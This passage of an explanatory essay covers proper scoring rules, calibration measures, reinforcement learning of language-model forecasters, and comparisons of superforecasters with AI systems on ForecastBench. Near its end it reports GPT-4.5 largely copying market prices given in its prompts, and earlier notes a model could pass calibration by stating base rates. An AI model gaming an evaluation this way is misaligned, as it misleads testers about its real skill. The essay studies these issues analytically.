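The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally. The log score penalizes the error at the low end three and a half times as heavily as the other. Under Beta(8,8), the penalty for that low-end error is almost zero, which would suit a town that acts only when ice is more likely than not but would be a poor choice for one that acts once the probability reaches 10%.

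The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein draws on Schervish's theorem to connect accuracy with practical value. If we average the losses from all the decisions someone might make using a probability, the result is a proper scoring rule. So a person who knows which decisions they will face has a reason to prefer one rule over another.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A single score mixes the forecaster's calibration and discrimination with the difficulty of the questions. In 1973, Allan Murphy found a way to separate them. Put all the questions with the same forecast f into one group, and let o be the share of them on which the event happened. By the same algebra as in the honesty proof, the average Brier score within the group is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over the groups, with larger groups counting for more, and rearranging gives

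Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average of (f − o)². Discrimination is the average of (o − b)², where b is the share of events that happened across all the questions. Uncertainty is b(1 − b). (Meteorologists call calibration error "reliability".)

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 on five questions, and four of those events happen. The forecaster gives 0.2 on another five, and one happens. The forecasts match the frequencies exactly, so the calibration error is 0. Half of all the events happened, and each group's frequency is 0.3 away from that, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. Scoring the questions one by one gives the same result, because eight of them score 0.04 each and two score 0.64 each, for a total of 1.6 and an average of 0.16.

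The table compares this forecaster with four others who answer the same ten questions.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Infinite |
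| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.33 |

The forecaster who always says 0.5 has no calibration error but gets a worse Brier score than the timid forecaster (0.6 and 0.4) and the overconfident one (1 and 0), because both of them separate likely events from unlikely ones. The timid and overconfident forecasters tie on the Brier score, although their errors would matter to different people, while the log score penalizes the overconfident one far more. The forecaster who gets the groups backwards discriminates between them as well as the best forecaster does, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from calibration error.

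Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Tornadoes occurred on only 1.8% of the occasions Finley forecast, so someone who gave a 1.8% chance every time would have scored 0.018, far better than 0.16, without knowing anything about a particular day's weather.

The decomposition also explains what was wrong with Finley's forecasts. If "tornado" counts as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%, the Brier score is 0.034, nearly twice as bad as the constant 1.8%. Discrimination is 0.003 and calibration error is 0.019, mostly because so few of the tornado forecasts came true. Relabelling "tornado" as 28% and "no tornado" as 0.9%, the rates at which tornadoes followed each call, removes the calibration error and lowers the score to 0.015. Finley's forecasts then beat the constant one. (The new labels come from the same record that the score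 uses, so new forecasts would probably do slightly worse.)

### Using a score as a training reward

Calculating a proper score requires only a forecast and an outcome, so developers can also use the score to train a forecaster. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes how to do this with events that have already resolved. A language model is given only information from before a cutoff date and gives a probability, and its reward depends on what happened afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model typically answers each question several times, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

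One outcome carries little information about a probability. A model that gives a fair die a 1/6 chance of landing on six is right, but whenever a six comes up, a model that said 100% gets a better reward. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much this randomness affects training, using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the training used the correct answer. Another treated the answer as a percentage and replaced it with 100 or 0 at random, so that an answer of 30 became 100 in 30% of cases. After 512 examples, the model trained on correct answers got about 75% of the problems right. The models trained on the random 100s and 0s averaged about 65%, no better than a model rewarded only for formatting its answers properly.

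A popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can make matters worse. It subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This division can undo the scoring rule's propriety. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model samples two forecasts, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast has the better log score by 0.12. If it doesn't, the 80% forecast is better by 0.69. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these advantages are 0.09 and 0.14, so the honest forecast scores better on average. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation makes the better forecast's advantage the same size in both cases. Since the 90% forecast is better four times out of five, training pushes the model towards it, and then towards more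 extreme forecasts.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first trained a very simple model on simulated questions from 20 categories with known probabilities, using the log score as the reward. With standard GRPO, the model learned to forecast 1%, the lowest value available, for every category with a true probability below 50%, and 99%, the highest, for every category above it. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies after sorting the forecasts into bins, was 0.24. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the error was 0.002.

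They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The two versions were on the right side of 50% in 67% and 68% of cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Training on real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found the same overconfidence on real events in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, gave it recent news headlines, and based its reward on the Brier score. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, it gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press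 event. Without the division, only 7.9% of the forecasts were that extreme, although some of the model's reasoning turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

Their best system used another algorithm that avoids the division, and it combined seven forecasts for each question. They trained it on the 10,000 market questions plus 100,000 that a language model had generated, then tested it on 1,265 later questions.

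| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Best trained system | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger reasoning model, but training closed less than half of the gap between the original model and the market. In a simulation with one-share bets on every question, the system would have made a $52 profit on $433 of bets. Almost all of the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. When market prices were close to 0% or 100%, betting against them did no better than chance.

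Levy had less success training on outcomes. Models that looked up old versions of Wikipedia pages and trained on resolved questions ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy then trained on Polymarket prices instead, which removes the noise of single outcomes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model. But this compares forecasts with other forecasts. A model trained to match prices will also learn the market's mistakes, and scoring it against those prices won't penalize them.

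The failure with outcomes may be due more to the algorithm than to the outcomes. In a note from October 2026, Levy regretted not removing the division from GRPO and accepted that this weakens the outcome-based results. A 2026 blog post, *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, reports large gains from training on real outcomes with better tools for finding information, but the test had only 100 questions.

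Another way to reduce the noise is to average many outcomes before computing the reward. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained models to estimate a team's chance of winning partway through an American football game. Rewarding forecasts based on the result of each game failed, so they used the share of past teams that had won from a similar position instead. With this reward, a model with 7 billion parameters became as well calibrated as the betting market. The method needs a long history of similar situations, which most questions about wars or new technologies lack.

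It is also unclear how far these skills extend beyond the test questions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* gave its model a fixed set of headlines, so the training never taught the model to look for information itself, as *FutureWorld* (2026) points out. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that another model, trained on tens of thousands of questions from the news, has not yet been tested in expert tournaments or with real-money bets.

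### Five proper rewards, five different forecasters

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether the choice of proper rule affects what a model learns. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the same 7,076 questions about news events, using GRPO without the division. The copies had the same settings and number of training steps and differed only in their reward. The five rewards were the log score, the Brier score, the two Beta rules and the spherical score, which divides the probability given to what happened by √(q² + (1 − q)²).

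They then asked each model for five separate forecasts on each of 965 new questions. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Expected calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
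| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The original model beat that score, and training on the log or Brier score more than doubled its margin. Training on the Beta(8,8) score improved calibration much less. That fits its weighting, since the score barely penalises errors among low forecasts and most of these events did not happen.

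But the weighting can't explain all of the differences. If it did, each model should have scored best on the rule it was trained on. Instead, the model trained on Beta(8,8) came last of the five on that rule, and the model trained on the Brier score came first. The Brier-trained model also came first on the spherical score, and the log-trained model came first on Beta(2,8). The shape of a reward also affects how easily a model learns from a limited number of noisy examples, and training on Beta(8,8) seems to have worked poorly even for the forecasts it rewards. The models also wrote different amounts of reasoning, from an average of 363 tokens (pieces of words) with the spherical reward to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), so they did not use equal amounts of computation.

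Small gaps in the table mean little, because the main comparison used only one trained model per rule. Turtel and colleagues also trained three new models with the log reward and three with the Brier reward. The log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and the same average discrimination. Their average calibration error was still lower (0.043 against 0.066).

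The Brier-trained and log-trained models also differed in how they improved, and this difference persisted in the repetition. The researchers used a statistical model to divide each improvement in the Brier score into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), less noise (scatter unrelated to outcomes) and more information about what will happen. The Brier-trained models had gained more information, while the log-trained ones had less noise and less bias. Someone who acts on a single forecast might prefer less noise, but someone who can average several forecasts might prefer more information, because averaging removes much of the noise.

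### Adding a score to a reward for correct answers

Most questions that people ask a language model need an answer as well as a probability. The usual reward for such questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer the model knew. Rewarding only the Brier score of the model's stated confidence would be worse, because the model could give an answer certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence in it, and receive a perfect score.

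Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the two together. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward for an answer is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. It is then p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The log score doesn't work here because its penalties are too large. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence, for a reward of 0.

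The experiments used the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. Some of the necessary paragraphs had been removed, so the model could not always know the answer. The trained models were then tested on six unfamiliar sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, science and obscure facts.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar task | Calibration error, familiar task | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
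|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the familiar task, the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also helped a great deal on unfamiliar tasks, where training for correctness alone made calibration worse than it was before training. But the gap between confidence and accuracy on those tasks was still 21 percentage points, seven times the gap on the familiar task. A developer who tested only on questions like those in training would have badly overestimated how far to trust the model's confidence elsewhere. Models trained on mathematics with the same reward showed a similar pattern, with a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects.

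The new reward accounts for most of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only for correctness to write out an analysis of its uncertainty, its calibration error on unfamiliar tasks fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. The better-calibrated model was still partly incoherent. On unfamiliar tasks, it often gave several incompatible answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

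### What propriety does and does not promise

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe, even if the belief is wrong. A doctor who thinks bad air causes epidemics expects to score best by forecasting from that theory. A poor score will count against the forecasts, but it won't show the doctor that germs are the cause. The proof also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the chance of the event, which is false if people change their behaviour because of it.

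A proper scoring rule also doesn't determine which forecasts a model will give after training. All five rewards in the August 2026 experiment have their best expected score at the same forecasts, so a model with unlimited data and a perfect training method would give the same answers under any of them. After 200 training steps the models still differed, and standard GRPO can push a model's forecasts to 1% and 99% even with a strictly proper reward. A trained model's probabilities therefore have to be tested against new outcomes, whatever the reward.

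## What does a good calibration result prove?

Developers who test a model's forecasts against new outcomes often summarise its calibration in a single number. A good number is easy to misread because it depends partly on chance and the tester's method, and a forecaster can get one without knowing anything about the subject.

### From a diagram to a number

A reliability diagram plots forecasts against how often the events happened. The tester sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots one point per bin. Its horizontal position is the average forecast in the bin, and its vertical position is the share of those events that happened. A calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal. If events given 90% happen 75% of the time, and events given 10% happen 25% of the time, the points form a flatter line, which is a sign of overconfidence.

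Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |f_b − o_b|

Here bin b contains n_b of the n forecasts, f_b is their average, and o_b is the share of their events that happened. The overconfident forecaster above has an ECE of 0.15.

The result depends on where the tester puts the bin edges. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) shows this by plotting the same rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Language models are especially hard to test because they tend to repeat a few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's stated confidence on the MMLU exam clustered at values such as 90%, 95% and 100%, and its ECE differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins.

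*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where the ECE depends on the choice of bins. In the climate where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE of zero. If this forecaster starts saying 51% before wet days and 49% before dry ones, the forecasts are slightly closer to the truth. But if we compare each forecast with its own outcomes, the error rises to 0.49, because it always rains after a 51% forecast and never after a 49% one. With ten equal bins, the ECE is also 0.49, because the edge at 50% separates the two forecasts. With eleven, both forecasts fall into the middle bin and the ECE is zero.

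Błasiok and colleagues instead propose measuring the distance from calibration, the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In this example, moving every forecast by one percentage point to 50% would be enough, so the distance is 0.01.

Nobody can calculate this distance exactly from a list of forecasts and outcomes. The nearest calibrated forecaster might give different probabilities to two cases that received the same forecast, and the list doesn't describe the cases. Błasiok and colleagues proved that such a list can at best place the distance between some value and roughly its square root, so a tester might learn only that it lies between 0.01 and 0.1. They also correct the usual method by adding the width of the bins to the ECE. Apart from sampling error, the total is never less than the true distance, so an ECE of 0.04 with ten bins shows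 only that the forecaster is within 0.14 of calibration. Some recent benchmarks, such as *ConfidenceBench* (2026), report a ten-bin ECE alongside a smoothed version that averages over neighbouring forecasts and needs no bins.

### Chance makes perfect forecasters look miscalibrated

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 200 questions, with 20 forecasts at each of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. We expect 13 of the 20 events given 65% to happen, but the actual number will vary. About nine times in ten, it will be between 10 and 16, or 50% to 80% of the events. ECE counts every gap as positive, so an excess in one bin can't cancel a shortfall in another. This forecaster's ECE will average 0.07, and more than four in five such forecasters will have one above 0.05.

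The table gives the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly across the bins, each at the midpoint of its bin.

| Questions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

These figures are large compared with many published results. For example, Polymarket's prices had an ECE of 0.043 on the 1,265 questions that Turtel and colleagues used to test their forecasting model. If the prices were spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.03 on that many questions, so the market's true calibration error may be lower than 0.043.

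Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same problem with realistic forecasts. They simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 images each time, and the standard calculation consistently gave it a large error. They also tested how many cases it takes to detect real miscalibration, using a version of ECE that squares the gaps. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 cases. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts gave less biased results than bins of equal width.

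A tester can show the effect of chance by adding consistency bars to the reliability diagram. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced these bars, which mark how far each point could plausibly stray if the forecaster were calibrated. For the 20 events given 65%, a 90% bar would run from 50% to 80%. A point inside its bar is no evidence of miscalibration, though with so few questions a badly calibrated forecaster's point could easily fall there too.

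*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that no estimate of calibration error is unbiased, even in the simplest setting. ECE tends to overestimate the error, while the paper's own method tends to underestimate it. The method uses some of the questions to learn a correction, such as "treat 90% as 75%", and then measures how much the correction improves the score on the remaining questions. On average, this improvement can't exceed the true calibration error. A clearly positive result is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a result near zero may mean only that the method failed to find the right correction.

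### Passing without any knowledge

Even with unlimited questions and a perfect measure, calibration would be a weak test of knowledge, because a model can pass simply by stating the base rate every time. In the experiment that compared five training rewards, a constant forecast of 28.5%, the base rate of the test questions, would have had an ECE of zero and beaten every trained model on that measure, despite its worse Brier score. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of a similar problem with models that are usually right. A model that gets 95% of its answers right can report 95% confidence in all of them and appear well calibrated, even if it can't tell which ones are wrong.

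To do this, the forecaster has to know the base rate in advance. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The result seemed so implausible that several journals rejected the paper without review, and it took seven years to appear in print.

Oakes had already proved that no coherent forecaster could do this, because the weather might depend on the forecast. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids the problem by randomising. Take Belot's weather, in which it snows exactly when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%, and the weather is fixed before the toss. The weather then can't depend on which forecast the coin picks, so in the long run snow will follow both forecasts about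 equally often. If it snows on half of all days, each forecast will be wrong by only one point. If it snows more or less often, the forecaster has to move the pair of forecasts up or down. The hard part is proving that some rule for moving them always works.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) sets out a short proof from 1995. The proof uses a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker that lasts T days. Each day the rainmaker decides whether it rains, while the forecaster picks one of N evenly spaced forecasts. Both can randomise, and both remember all previous days, but neither sees the other's current choice before making their own. The forecaster's penalty at the end is the average gap between forecasts and frequencies.

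First, suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy but not the results of the rainmaker's dice rolls. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted forecast. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the penalty. Luck adds at most ½√(N/T) on average, which is also 1/(2N) when T = N³. So against any known strategy, the forecaster can keep the expected penalty to at most 1/N.

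The forecaster doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it doesn't need to. The theorem applies to games with finitely many possible moves in which both players can randomise. If the forecaster has a good enough reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies, the theorem guarantees a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them. Hart points out that this kind of reasoning normally fails. For example, the fact that every child has a mother doesn't imply that one person is the mother of every child.

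The forecaster can therefore guarantee an expected error of at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days, and at most 1 point after a million days (about 2,700 years). Hart's proof shows that a suitable strategy exists without constructing it, but other proofs give explicit procedures, some very simple.

### Harder tests and the same trick

A critic might respond by checking calibration on selected days, as Dawid's critic did. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) describe a climate with a repeating pattern of two dry days followed by two wet ones. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then. The critic could keep adding such checks, but Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a randomising forecaster can eventually pass every check on an endless list,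 even one that includes every check a computer program could carry out.

In the same year, Alvaro Sandroni proved a much more general result. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days, and anyone who reports the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can use a randomised strategy that has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather. The proof uses the same game. If the forecaster knew how nature chose the weather, they could report the true probabilities and pass. So the forecaster has a good reply to everything nature might do, and a minimax theorem shows that a single randomised strategy works against all of it. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones.

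*Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys many results of this type. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the theorem to tests with no time limit for passing a forecaster, as long as the tests fail a bad forecaster after finitely many days and use only the forecasts the forecaster actually made. Tests that also use the forecasts the forecaster would have made in different weather can catch an ignorant forecaster, but this can take an extremely long time.

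Limits on computing power can also stop a forecaster from passing a test without knowledge of the weather. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that treats the weather record as a code for a large number followed by its factors, and fails any forecaster who didn't expect the factors to be correct. The test runs quickly, but to pass it without knowing about the weather, a forecaster would need an efficient way to factor large numbers. The security of many encryption systems relies on nobody having one.

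These theorems mainly limit what a tester can conclude from a pass alone. They are no reason to suspect that forecasters with good records are cheating. The strategies depend on learning each outcome before making the next forecast. A language model that answers a fixed batch of questions doesn't get that feedback, so it couldn't use these strategies, though it could still give the base rate every time.

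### Scores and rivals

No trick can guarantee a good Brier score, because the score also rewards discrimination. If rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, every forecaster's Brier score will be about 0.25 or worse in the long run. If the weather follows a pattern, a forecaster can do much better only by separating wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

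But a score has no natural pass mark, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are, which the tester may not know. Foster and Vohra make this point about the log score, and they recommend using proper scores to compare forecasters, not to decide whether a single forecaster is right.

Comparing forecasters also makes calibration tests harder to game. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a cross-calibration test, which groups days by the forecasts of everyone taking part. Suppose it rains every other day, and one forecaster always says 50% while another correctly says 100% or 0%. It rains on every day when the second says 100%, so the first fails the test on those days. The second is calibrated in every group. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass with high probability, whatever the others say. Foster and Vohra report that an ignorant forecaster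 has no strategy that guarantees a pass.

This protection can fail if a forecaster knows exactly how a rival makes forecasts, because the forecaster can then treat the comparison as one more known test, and the earlier theorems apply again. Olszewski and Sandroni also studied comparisons in which no forecaster knows the truth. If a test is bound to select a forecaster who knows the truth, several ignorant forecasters can each pass with false forecasts, without coordinating. Beating a weak rival therefore shows only that a forecaster is more skilled than that rival.

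### Repairing calibration without losing discrimination

A forecaster who adopted one of the ignorant strategies would gain calibration by ignoring everything they knew about the weather. Foster and Hart found a better option, which they call calibeating. Whenever the original forecaster says 70%, the new forecast is the share of earlier days with a 70% forecast on which it rained. If it rained on 40% of those days, the new forecast is 40%.

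The procedure quickly improves the forecasts of the forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.0625. Suppose the procedure gives 50% the first time each forecast appears, when there is no history to use. From the third day on, it gives 100% before wet days and 0% before dry ones. Its average score is 0.005 after 100 days and keeps falling. The procedure can't improve the forecasts of the forecaster who always says 50%.

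Foster and Hart proved that, in the long run, the new forecasts beat the original Brier score by at least the whole of the original calibration error, even if an adversary chooses both the weather and the forecasts. With k possible forecasts and t days, they fall short of this target by at most

k(ln t + 1)/t

For a forecaster who uses the eleven values 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, the shortfall could be as large as 0.087 after 1,000 days, but no more than 0.011 after 10,000. The new forecasts may not be perfectly calibrated, though a randomised version of the procedure also achieves perfect calibration.

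This result was specific to the Brier score. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) examine other proper scoring rules with bounded penalties, which excludes the log score. Calibration carries over automatically, because a small calibration error under the Brier score implies a small one under all of these rules. Calibeating may not carry over, and they give an example of forecasts that calibeat another set under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. Both sets are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only because of discrimination, which different rules can rank differently. A stronger procedure that tracks the original and new forecasts together works for all of the bounded rules at once.

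The same paper explains why calibration is worth having even though it is poor evidence of expertise. If the forecasts are calibrated, the town that grits its roads when the chance of ice is above 10% couldn't have saved money in the long run by responding differently to any particular forecast, such as by gritting at 5% or waiting until 20%. Foster and Hart proved that calibration is equivalent to this guarantee holding for every decision with bounded gains and losses. The town might still save a great deal by finding a forecaster who discriminates better.

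### Updating on a pass or a fail

How much a calibration result proves depends on who else would have got it. Suppose 300 forecasters take a test. A hundred know the subject well, a hundred know only the base rate, and a hundred know a little but are badly overconfident. In each of the first two groups, 95 pass, while only 20 of the overconfident forecasters do.

Only 5 of the 90 who fail know the subject well. That is about 6%, down from 33% before the test, so a failure is strong evidence that something is wrong with the forecasts. Of the 210 who pass, 95 know the subject well. That is 45%, a modest increase. Suppose the tester also requires a Brier score clearly better than the base rate's, and this eliminates 90 of the 95 remaining base-rate forecasters and nobody else. Then 95 of the 120 who are left, or 79%, know the subject well.

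## How well calibrated are people and language models on questions that have resolved?

Weather forecasters probably have the longest calibration record of any profession. The US National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked several years of forecasts for Chicago and found that the observed frequency of rain was close to the forecast probability.

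Forecasting rain is a good way to learn calibration because forecasters see the outcome within a day, make thousands of similar forecasts, and can't affect the weather by predicting it. But a forecaster can know the right probability and publish a different one. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers resent unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they don't need, so the channel had a reason to exaggerate small chances.

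### The Good Judgment Project

Political forecasters get less feedback, and their questions rarely repeat. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament to test how well people could forecast political events. Participants forecast, for example, whether a country would leave the eurozone by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was the most successful team. It recruited thousands of volunteers, who gave probabilities, could revise them as often as they liked until a question closed, and received Brier scores.

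The researchers also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without a short training course in probability. Both the training and the teamwork improved accuracy. After each year, the researchers moved the top 2% of forecasters into teams of their own and called them superforecasters. Some people in any top 2% are there by luck, so later questions were a fairer test of skill. The superforecasters stayed well ahead of the other volunteers on those questions.

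Moore, Swift and colleagues analysed three years of the tournament in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017). Overall, the volunteers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points, mostly because of their most confident forecasts. As news came in and a question neared its deadline, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

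Averaging the forecasts of calibrated people can produce a miscalibrated forecast. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters with separate pieces of evidence each arrive at 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone with both would put the odds at 49 to 9, or 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, which is too close to 50%. The Good Judgment Project therefore pushed its averages away from 50% before submitting them.

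Prediction markets combine people's beliefs through prices instead, and they are usually well calibrated. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.037 for market prices, close to Polymarket's 0.043 in the experiment by Turtel and colleagues.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. A program generates half of them from data series, such as share prices or counts of riots. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In the main tournament, entrants see each market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due.

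Entrants who join at different times answer different questions, so the scores need a correction for difficulty. On market questions, the institute subtracts the market price's Brier score from the entrant's. On data questions, it estimates difficulty from how all the forecasters did. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5.

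Nine months later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system searches for news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

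The institute tested the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The data therefore fit both equality and a modest lead for either side, though the institute said the results supported parity better than an AI lead.

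Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected a week later in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024. The AI systems have improved continually since then. The superforecasters also gave only one round of forecasts, worked mostly alone and had little opportunity to update, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work.

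This is a fair objection to any claim about superforecasters at their best. It is weaker as a complaint that the benchmark relies on individuals working alone, because the benchmark uses the median of their forecasts, which already benefits somewhat from combining them. The age of the human forecasts matters most on the data questions. No model released since then has answered the same data questions as the superforecasters, so the institute has to compare the two through a chain of older models that overlap with both. It planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026.

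Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on interest rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market probability was in the low 90s. The superforecasters' forecast was better, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score only 0.0064 worse. A few decisions on which all the forecasters leaned the same way can't show who is more skilled.

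### Did anyone beat the market?

The more serious worry is that an entrant who sees a market price can submit it unchanged and, because market prices are good forecasts, earn a respectable score without forecasting anything. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and that it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

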